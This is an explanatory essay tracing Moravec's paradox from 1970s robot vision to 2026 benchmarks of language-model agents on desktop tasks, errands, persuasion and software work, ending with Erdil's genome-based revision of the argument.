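# Moravec's Paradox and the Gap Between Language Models' Words and Their Actions

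## What did Moravec's paradox originally say?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that it is easier to get computers to do some things people find hard, such as playing checkers, than things people do without effort, such as seeing and walking. It is named after Hans Moravec, who wrote robot vision programs at Stanford in the 1970s and later worked at Carnegie Mellon. Several researchers made similar remarks in the 1980s, but people usually quote the version in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He was writing about robots and the programs of his day. Some researchers have since applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they write and argue well but act less reliably on long practical tasks.

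### Logic, checkers and a summer of vision

The paradox was surprising because the earliest programs in artificial intelligence (AI) could already do some tasks that people find hard. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, found proofs in formal logic for 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) reported that Samuel's program could occasionally beat champions, that a chess program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open, and that an MIT system called Mathlab did symbolic algebra and calculus better, in many ways, than most people trained in them.

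People treat skill at logic and chess as a sign of intelligence, so it was natural to suppose that a machine with those skills was close to having most of the rest. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. According to Szeliski's standard textbook *Computer Vision* (2022), early AI researchers believed that proving theorems and planning were intrinsically harder than perceiving. Szeliski explains that they were wrong because vision is an inverse problem. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, and many arrangements of objects, surfaces and lamps could have produced the same grid. The program has to work backwards from the grid to the arrangement that produced it.

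An MIT memo of July 1966 gives a good idea of how the problem looked beforehand. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) proposed using the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The program would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the regions, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. In July the group would handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August it would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

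The popular story that MIT gave an undergraduate the whole of computer vision as a holiday job is only partly true, according to Turk (2016), *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a laboratory mailing list. Turk had heard Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT group with Papert, tell a class that they were not so naive. Minsky explained that the memo set one specific early goal, and that his group put the undergraduate Gerald Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes. Even so, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer vision* lecture slides, the project underestimated the challenge and was limited to "blocks world", scenes made of plain geometric solids. Objects such as cups and tools were left for later. More than four years later, the same laboratory was still seeking military research money for a vision project, which has its own chapter in Minsky and Papert (1970), *Proposal to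 ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*.

In *Robots That Rove* (1984), Moravec wrote that the first camera-and-arm systems could "sometimes, with luck, correctly locate and grab a block", even though they used more powerful computers and larger programs than those that had already handled chess, geometry and calculus.

### Moravec's claim

The paradox gets its name from a sentence in the opening pages of *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

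This is a modest statement. Moravec compared how much trouble people had programming the computers of the time to do two small groups of tasks. He gave no rule there for ranking the many human skills that lie between playing checkers and walking across a room. Ten years earlier, in 1978, he had come closer to a general rule when he wrote that the hardest tasks to automate were those "that humans do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". That list includes common sense reasoning, which is not a sensorimotor skill (a skill in perceiving the physical world and moving in it).

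The 1984 article gives figures for the contrast. Computers of that year could add millions of times faster than a person, and expert systems, programs that reason by rules within a narrow specialty, ran at roughly human speed. Yet a computer of the same class needed five hours to drive the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, across a large room. The Cart moved a metre at a time, and the computer worked on the pictures for about fifteen minutes between moves. Neptune, a later robot that Moravec's group built at Carnegie Mellon, made the crossing in under an hour.

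Moravec had two explanations for why the same kind of machine can be a million times faster than a person at one task and far slower at another. One was about computation and the other about evolution. He tended to present them together, but either could be right without the other.

### The computational explanation

On this account, perceiving simply takes far more processing than reasoning step by step, and the computers of the time did not have it. The idea goes back to Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay he wrote as a Stanford student. His estimate started from the human eye:

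- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points.
- The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He therefore allowed a thousand operations per image.
- The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-point image.
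- A PDP-10, the computer most AI laboratories used, needed at least 160 seconds for a single operation of this kind, even with carefully hand-written code.

Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a shortfall of a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec cut this by a factor of about ten, reasoning that a flexible computer would not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and estimated that matching human sight would take 100,000 PDP-10s.

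He then made a second estimate that didn't rely on vision. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off once a millisecond. That gives 40 trillion bits of change per second, against at most ten million for the PDP-10. The ratio is four million, which Moravec reported as about a million. He admitted that the assumptions were crude. As he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his estimate for the whole brain rose from roughly one trillion operations a second in the 1970s to ten trillion in the mid-1980s, and later to a hundred trillion. A hundredfold change makes the estimates useless for forecasting a date, but it does little to weaken the claim that a machine doing one million operations a second was far too slow.

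In the 1976 essay, Moravec mostly complains that a shortage of computing power was holding back all of AI research. He compared the field to people trying to build aircraft without decent engines: "With enough power anything will fly." He didn't clearly contrast perception with reasoning until the 1978 version, where he placed the shortfall specifically in the functions "for which humans are specially wired".

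Moravec's plainest explanation of why reasoning takes so little computation is in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). A computer does arithmetic with about as few switching operations as the job allows. A person doing long division uses tens of billions of neurons, which evolved for sight and movement, to handle about one digit a second. If those neurons were rewired into ten billion small adding circuits, the brain would outperform the early computers a millionfold. Computers therefore seem powerful at arithmetic mainly because people are so bad at it, far worse than they are at recognising everyday objects. William Shanks, for example, spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, but every digit after the 527th was wrong in the result he published in 1873.

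John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, read the 1976 essay within weeks and disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) called Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times more powerful, which was a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision" if they were programmed well enough. The "perhaps" suggests that he, like Moravec, thought vision was more demanding.

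His best point was a calculation from Moravec's own numbers. At a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take around nine hours. If speed were the only thing missing, somebody could run a slow but correct vision program over a weekend, but nobody had such a program.

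That seems a strong objection, since slowness can explain why a robot takes five hours to cross a room but cannot by itself explain why nobody knew which operations to apply to the picture. Moravec's essay partly answers it. He wanted fast machines partly as laboratory equipment, so that researchers could try out rival methods and throw most of them away, and a researcher who waits two days for each picture will not try many. McCarthy partly conceded this when he wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase. In Moravec's later account, the disagreement had hardened, and McCarthy held that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's final position, in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), was that one could plausibly believe existing hardware was sufficient for reasoning, but that the belief was "preposterous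 for sensing".

Later events mostly supported Moravec. By his account, the computers available to robot researchers stayed at about one million instructions a second for decades, then rose through ten and a hundred million to a thousand million from about 1990. In those years research robots began to map office corridors, and vehicles drove themselves, mostly unaided, across whole countries. But he also reported that in 1992 his group found ways to build three-dimensional maps with a hundredth of the computation, so some of the progress he credited to faster machines came from better methods.

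### The evolutionary explanation

The other explanation concerns how the brain came to be so good at perception. Moravec had it in print by 1984, four years before *Mind Children*. Human senses and muscle control had been developing for a billion years, he wrote, and common sense reasoning for perhaps a million. Deep abstract thinking was "little more than a parlor trick" that a few people had learned over a few thousand years. In the book he was a little more generous and allowed abstract thought up to 100,000 years. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

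1. Natural selection keeps improving a skill for as long as the skill matters to survival, so an old skill has had more improvement than a recent one.
2. Seeing and moving are very old. Abstract reasoning is very recent.
3. A highly refined skill runs mostly outside awareness, so it feels effortless. A recent, poorly refined skill feels like hard work.
4. The more refined the brain's way of doing something, the harder it is for an engineer to match.
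5. Therefore skills that feel effortless should be hard to build into machines, while skills that feel laborious need not be.

The conclusion predicts that skills humans find effortless will be hard for machines. For skills humans find laborious, the claim is deliberately weaker, only that they may be easy for machines. Moravec wrote that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it".

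The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is about engineering and does not follow from the biology. Even if evolution has refined a skill for half a billion years, a designer may be able to match it by other means, as aircraft match birds without flapping. Moravec himself used evolution as encouragement as well as warning. In 1978 he argued that if nature had stumbled on a device, designing one equally good could not be impossibly difficult. The two uses are compatible, since a thing can be hard and still possible, but they show that a skill's age alone does little to establish how hard it is to engineer.

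The choice between these explanations also matters in practice. If robots lack computing power, a machine a million times faster should let them see and walk tolerably well, once people have had time to experiment with it. If they lack the quality of evolution's design, faster machines help only to the extent that someone finds that design or a substitute for it. Moravec combined the two explanations by saying that evolution had packed so much efficient machinery into perception that only an enormous computer could match it. He therefore expected cheap computing to close the gap, and in 1984 he estimated that this would take twenty years.

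### Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best", and added that people notice the simple mental processes that go wrong more than the complex ones that never do. This resembles the third step above, without the evolutionary history. It mattered for AI at the time because programmers wrote the rules by hand. A chess player could tell a programmer something useful about why she moved a knight, but not about how she recognized it as a knight.

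Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI researchers thought of intelligence as "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, calculus and proving theorems. Telling a coffee cup from a chair did not count, since a four-year-old could do it. On this view, the paradox was surprising partly because researchers had assumed that what was hard for them was hard in general. Guided by this view, Brooks began building insect-level robots in the mid-1980s, using layers of simple behaviours that connected sensing directly to movement, without abstract reasoning.

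The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

Pinker's slogan covers much more than Moravec's sentence because it isn't limited to sensing and moving. "Easy" includes anything people do without strain, such as chatting, noticing that a friend is upset, or remembering halfway through an errand what the errand was for. Taken literally, the slogan is false, since adding two and two is easy for both people and computers, and unsolved problems in mathematics were, in 1994, hard for both. It also leaves out both of Moravec's explanations, so it gives no basis for predicting which easy things should be hard for machines, or why. People who apply the paradox to language models generally need the wider version, because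 a chatbot that botches an errand on a website has not failed at seeing or walking in any sense Moravec meant. Some critics doubt that even the narrow version is true, and Moravec's own views on where language belonged make it no easier to extend the paradox to language models.

### Language models and agents

Minsky's point about awareness applies to programs whose rules people write by hand. A language model is instead a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to answer and act usefully.

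The prediction stage is called pretraining. Developers feed the network a very large amount of mostly written material, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the word that actually came next. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program then adjusts all the network's numbers slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The network learns a good deal of grammar, fact and argument, because these help it predict the next word.

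A network at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers change that with further training, in which they score the model's output in two main ways. In human-rated training, people judge the answers, typically by picking the better of two. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers usually train another model to imitate those ratings, use it to score answers in bulk, and adjust the language model towards whatever scores well. In machine-checked training, a program does the scoring, for example by running a test suite on code or comparing the result of a sum with an answer key. Nobody needs to read the attempts, so the model can make a great many of them.

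An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions through tools and receiving the results. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web or open a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model is working from. The model then uses that result to write its next command, and the process repeats until the model reports that the job is done or somebody stops it. If asked to move a meeting, a chatbot that only produces text can draft an email about it, while an agent would look up the calendar, find a free hour, change the entry and send the email.

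Computer use is a kind of agent work in which the model operates ordinary software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The surrounding software sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an instruction, such as a click at a certain position, and the software then sends a new screenshot. The task requires some perception, but the screen is flat, well lit and fairly tidy, and the model doesn't have to control a robot arm or move across a room.

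## Do language models show a similar pattern?

### The argument in its modern form

In *Computer Use*, Yu Su (2025), who studies language-model agents at Ohio State University, applied Moravec's comparison to agents that operate computers. Su noted that several laboratories' models had solved that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems to gold-medal standard, and that models wrote code well enough for people to build software just by describing it. Yet agents working on ordinary websites and desktop programs succeeded only about 30–60% of the time on academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of those tasks were far simpler than the ones people would want to hand over. Su estimated that many uses of an unattended agent need a success rate of 95% or more, so agents were still far from practical use.

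The argument can be put in five steps:

1. Language models match or beat skilled people at some work that most people find hard, such as competition mathematics or arguing a case in writing.
2. The same models often fail at work that people find easy, such as filling in a form on an unfamiliar website.
3. So how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a language model, and sometimes the order is reversed.
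4. The pattern has a cause. The easy skills may be older in evolution, or people may seldom write them down, or they may be expensive to judge, or the tasks may simply take longer.
5. The cause is still at work, so skills that people have documented well and can judge cheaply will keep arriving first, and practical skills will follow later.

Su argues for the first three steps and offers several reasons for the fourth, including that people never formally document much of what they know about using computers. The argument can fail in several ways. If agents have since learned to do the easy tasks, there is no pattern left to explain. If the pattern is real but comes only from the length of the tasks, step 5 has no basis, because that step relies on what people have written down and can judge.

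Steps 1 and 2 compare machines with people, so they need measurements of both. Su gives no human figure to compare with the 30–60%, and people don't score close to 100% either. In *OSWorld*, one of the three benchmarks Su named, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that people completed about 72% of the tasks, while the best model at the time completed 12%. The gap was therefore real in 2024, but it had narrowed a good deal by the time of Su's essay.

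### Persuasion, where people found the work hard

Mathematics is one example of step 1, but persuasion is a better test of the claim that models "argue well" because models can compete against people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026.

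In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a person or a language model, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. A control group chatted with a language model about something neutral. A persuader's effect is the extra movement in opinion compared with the control group, in percentage points.

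The researchers sought out strong human opponents for the models. They first ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth, with a random sample of 132 workers as a baseline. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The researchers compared these people with six models from four companies, which were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

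| Human persuaders | Movement in opinion they caused | Further movement the AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row isn't quite comparable to the others, because it compares the coached debaters with the models in that one experiment. In the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, using a tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Across the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and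 nobody's estimate exceeded the AI's.

Most of the AI's lead came from speed. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims in each conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

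So step 1 holds, with a qualification. At human speed, the models were as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. They exceeded human ability by producing more text per minute, a speed advantage like the one computers have long had at arithmetic. The experiments also measured how much readers changed their views, which is different from the quality of the arguments.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This isn't evidence that models act well, because the model only wrote messages and the participants made the donations.

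When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The setting also favoured the AI, because everyone typed, nobody knew the person they were talking to, and humans could not paste in prepared answers. People may well do better face to face, or with friends. The AI's advantage is also fairly new. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that one that competed against professional debaters couldn't match them.

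### Simple games in early 2025

Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, ran an early test of step 2 in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, play Wordle on the New York Times website by operating the mouse and keyboard. The player has six tries to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, green marks a letter in the right place, yellow marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey marks a letter that isn't in it.

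Claude played 63 daily puzzles between November 2024 and January 2025 and solved 17. It found the page, dealt with the privacy banner, closed the instructions and clicked again when a button did not respond, which one might have expected to be the hard part. But it sometimes misread the colour of a tile, and when the game rejected a guess, it did not delete the letters before typing the next one. On 29 December it entered the four-letter word WALK and then began typing MASH after it, which left the invalid word WALKM on the board. The game ignored everything it typed from then on, and Claude finally announced that it had won with HAPPY. It wrongly announced a win in 42 of the 63 games.

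Perez-Cruz and Shin then tried to find out which part of the task caused the failures. They gave the same puzzles to the ordinary chatbot version of Claude, with a picture of the board after each guess, and it solved 34. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 50 from the same kind of picture. When the researchers gave o1 the correct colours, it played about as well as a skilled person, by their informal assessment. When reading the pictures itself, o1 misread fewer than 2% of tiles, but those errors were enough to lose 13 games.

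This looks a lot like Moravec's original observation, since the models could do the word puzzle but lost games through mistakes in seeing and typing. However, the chatbot had more detailed instructions and a larger, cleaner picture than the agent, so the drop from 34 to 17 does not reflect only the difficulty of acting.

Their other trials also fit the pattern less neatly, because even in early 2025 clicking wasn't always the weak part. In a quiz on naming the people in 52 photographs, Claude handled the buttons and text boxes almost without error but got 15 of the names wrong. Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, filled in an online form competently but got a simple equation wrong and miscounted the letter A in a table.

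Perez-Cruz and Shin's main concern was recovery from error, and they concluded that the agents often failed to recognise their mistakes and so did not change course. They also predicted that models would soon pass the hardest academic tests, where the best scores were then in single digits, and that this would not bring general intelligence any closer. The first prediction was right. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports that the new model scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, one of the tests they had mentioned.

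### Long tasks on an ordinary desktop

Agents have also largely passed the simple benchmarks behind Su's 30–60%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies results the OSWorld team has checked, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 1 August 2026. That is higher than the 72% people scored, but the comparison is only approximate because the human figure comes from an earlier edition of the benchmark. If step 2 rested on short tasks with one or two programs, it would now be mostly out of date.

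XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which developed the benchmark, and its collaborators responded with a harder version, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The median task among its 108 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first version. The tasks run on a real desktop with working copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It must read the company's rules, find the receipts among old emails, match them against bank charges, and get the employee's details from a previous report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. One of the documents is inconsistent, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about it before submitting.

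At the end of each task, a program compares the computer's state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average. A model judges the few items that a program can't, such as whether an email suits its context. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with the most thinking time allowed, satisfied every checkpoint on 20.6% of tasks and cost about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 did so on 13.0%.

The XLANG team read the agents' records to see why they failed. Problems with clicking or coding caused only a minority of the failures. More often, the agents lost track of instructions they had already read, such as a required file format, kept following an old plan after a chat message had changed the rules, or guessed when they should have asked. They also often submitted work without checking it. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on correcting its own mistakes. A few failures looked like traditional perception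 problems. In one booking task, an advertisement drifted across the screen, and its close button had moved by the time the agent decided from a screenshot where to click.

A score of 20.6% doesn't by itself support step 2, because most of these tasks are not easy for people. Spending an hour and a half on expenses, spreadsheets and technical drawings is tiring and takes skill. The relevant evidence is how agents did on the tasks that people find easy.

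The XLANG team compared which tasks were easy or hard for people and for agents. They counted a task as easy for people if a skilled user needed less than half an hour, and as hard if it took more than two hours. For agents, they classified tasks by the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for them. This mismatch is the benchmark's closest result to Moravec's paradox. The team attributed it largely to things a person does without thinking, such as dealing with the moving advertisement or checking whether an edited video had come out right.

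But the evidence is thin. The percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so the group may have contained as few as nine tasks. Some of the five models were much weaker than the leaders, which pulls the average down. And "easy" here means short, which isn't quite what Moravec meant. The rest of the comparison also counts against a strong reading of step 3. Agents found 44.4% of the short tasks hard, 57.4% of the medium ones and 76.3% of the long ones, so on the whole the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents, though agents struggled with some that people found easy.

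Task length matters too. No agent in the comparison finished any of the longest tasks. Whether agents are weak at acting in general or only at sustaining it over long tasks is a separate question.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% do not measure the same thing

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That score and the 20.6% from June measure different things, so the increase doesn't mean that agents more than tripled their success rate in about three months.

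Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, distinguishes two scores. The strict score, which Epoch calls binary accuracy, is the percentage of tasks on which the agent satisfies every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it satisfies per task. An agent that satisfies 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on a task gets a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero for that task. OpenAI's 72.6% is a partial score. Opus 4.8, which finished 20.6% of tasks, has a partial score of 54.8%.

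Even 54.8% and 72.6% aren't exactly comparable. OpenAI used only those of the 108 tasks that work without internet access, and it used the benchmark's August release, while the June paper used an earlier one. Steel.dev, a company that keeps a public table of these results, warns that the two releases differ in both tasks and grading. The safest comparison is within OpenAI's table, where Astra scored 72.6% on the offline tasks, Claude Opus 5 70.2%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7%. Astra was also faster in a simulation of the delays, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for Sol.

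The two scores together show roughly how far the agents got on the tasks they did not finish. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, which account for 20.6 of its 54.8 points. The other 34.2 points came from the remaining 79.4% of tasks, an average of about 43% of the available credit on each. On average, then, Opus 4.8 was less than halfway through the tasks it did not finish, though the XLANG team's description of strict completion as a hard "last mile" may be true of some of them.

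OpenAI's announcement gives only Astra's partial score, but other agents' results allow a rough guess at its strict score. Snorkel AI, which helped to build *OSWorld 2.0*, runs a leaderboard for the benchmark. That leaderboard and Steel.dev's table together give strict scores for five of the results with partial scores between 68% and 74%. Those agents finished between 28% and 39% of tasks. If Astra is similar, it completes about a third, but this is only an estimate because the subset of tasks was different.

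By late November 2026 the highest strict score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting. The same table also lists 31.43% for the same model and setting, with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev records 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that run. The best strict result is therefore between the low thirties and the mid-forties. This is a large improvement on the 20.6% of five months earlier, but the best agents still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished.

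### Errands and professional work in late 2026

Several newer tests come closer to the errands people consider easy. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, which gives agents personal tasks in a made-up life with emails, calendars, receipts, chats, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. Its designers drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. Leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. The designers ran each task three times under identical conditions, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks.

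Some of the failures are the kind described in step 2. In one task the agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. The report has no figures for how people did on the same tasks, and parents do occasionally forget a child, just as people sometimes pay bills twice. It seems safe to assume that people would do better at remembering the school pickup, but much less safe to assume they would do better with a messy pile of invoices.

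Language models failed most of the professional tasks in one test. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report, covers GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November. The test spans 11 fields, from chip design to law, and allows up to eight hours per task. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, where the agent had to find what it needed among thousands of files. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back some of the leading models in cybersecurity and biology, but this doesn't explain the low scores in law and finance.

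Low scores on GDPx add little to the case for a modern Moravec's paradox, because tasks like chip design are hard for people too. GDPx does show that doing well on exam-style questions in a field doesn't carry over to a day's work in that field. That gap would exist even if people found the questions and the work equally hard.

OpenAI has published a much more favourable result. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes an internal test of tasks such as shopping, budgeting and apartment hunting. OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people about what they would like help with, then had about 100 users write the tasks and the marking criteria. Astra scored 80% overall, and 93.1% on finding the right kindergarten after a move. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had scored 49.3%.

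The same model may do much better on OpenAI's test than on ShellBench partly because tasks such as choosing a kindergarten or planning meals can end in a recommendation, which is close to what chatbots already do, whereas ShellBench includes bills, confidential records and traps. ShellBench also counts how often an agent gets the same task right three times in a row. OpenAI wrote and ran its own test, and companies have an interest in tests that show their products improving. But these reasons probably don't fully explain a rise of about 30 points within a year, and anybody who claims that agents can't do errands will need to check the claim again every few months.

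*OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes another benchmark, which appeared on 27 November and tests agents on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The benchmark's designers found that agents still fell well short of people on long tasks.

### Software, and the gap that remains

The clearest evidence against a general weakness at long practical work comes from software. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a 535,496-line toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days while one engineer supervised. The agents had to make a very large number of changes that worked together, which took far more than talking about code.

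A port moves an existing program to a new language or platform. This is an unusually favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one must do and agents can run both and compare them. A single project with an engineer watching also doesn't show how often such projects fail. Benchmark results are mixed. OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of software tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Snorkel AI lists a best score of only 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes across several files in real projects. Benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tasks, so scores like these can't show whether agents are better at programming than at expenses claims. The Bun port is more informative, because it shows that agents can sustain a very long piece of work when the goal is clear and the feedback is quick.

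Agents now do most of the short computer tasks that Su had in mind in 2025, so the paradox has much less to explain in software. The remaining difficulty is in longer jobs that involve several programs, missing information or changes along the way, and in open-ended work, where the agent also has to find out what the client wants. Physical control, the subject of Moravec's original remark, remains the furthest behind. Su expected human-level competence on a computer well before human-level robots, since software agents don't have to walk, handle objects or run on batteries.

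## Does evolutionary age explain which skills machines acquire first?

Moravec thought that the longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the harder it is to build into a machine. Language is a good test of this idea because machines now converse fluently and Moravec predicted, long before they could, how hard this would be.

### Where Moravec put language

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, wrote that computers were at their worst with the things most natural to people, "like seeing, hearing, language and common sense reasoning". He left language out of a similar list in another essay from the same year. Programs of the time could follow simplified typed English on a restricted subject, or pick out a spoken command from a vocabulary of about a hundred words. In the first essay, he attributed the difficulty to the computing required, not to evolutionary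 age. He argued that large parts of the nervous system serve these skills, so computers were unlikely to match people until they could process as much data as those parts do.

Twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gave a fuller ranking of skills as a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation were the lowlands, theorem proving and chess the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the high peaks. He wrote that people are strong in areas that have long mattered for survival and weak in things far removed from it. He compared computing power to a slow flood that had begun to drown the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and he predicted that at the current rate it would cover the peaks within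 another fifty years.

This map has no label for language, but conversation must lie near the top, because Moravec expected machines to talk as intelligently as any person about any subject only once the water had covered the highest peaks. His earlier paper *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gave a timetable with a similar order. Robots would have the brainpower of a reptile by about 2010, learn like a small mammal in the following decade, and picture their surroundings like a monkey in the 2020s. In the 2030s engineers would join these robots to reasoning programs that had been improving separately.

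Language models gained skills in a different order from the one Moravec's map implies. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models moved people's opinions further than champion debaters did, at a time when robots were still far behind people at handling everyday objects. The map places those two skills at about the same height, meaning they should be about equally hard for machines. One can defend the map a little, because the participants typed to strangers whose faces they never saw, which leaves out much of what people mean by social interaction. But holding one's own in conversation on any policy issue is still a skill well above the map's foothills.

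### Erdil's revision

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to improve Moravec's explanation. He thought it captured something important but that evolutionary age alone was not enough. Basic communication is very old, for instance, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people can.

Erdil's version starts from how little information the genome can hold. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. If the strength of each connection takes one byte to record, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has around 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. (At two bits per pair the maximum is about 750 megabytes, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) On his figures the brain contains about 250,000 times as much information as the genome, and people share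 much of that genome with plants, which have no nervous system.

The genome cannot list the brain's connections. Erdil concluded that it has room only for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that the rest must come from experience. On this view, evolution's role was closer to designing a neural network and deciding how to train it than to the training itself, which adjusts the network's connections directly.

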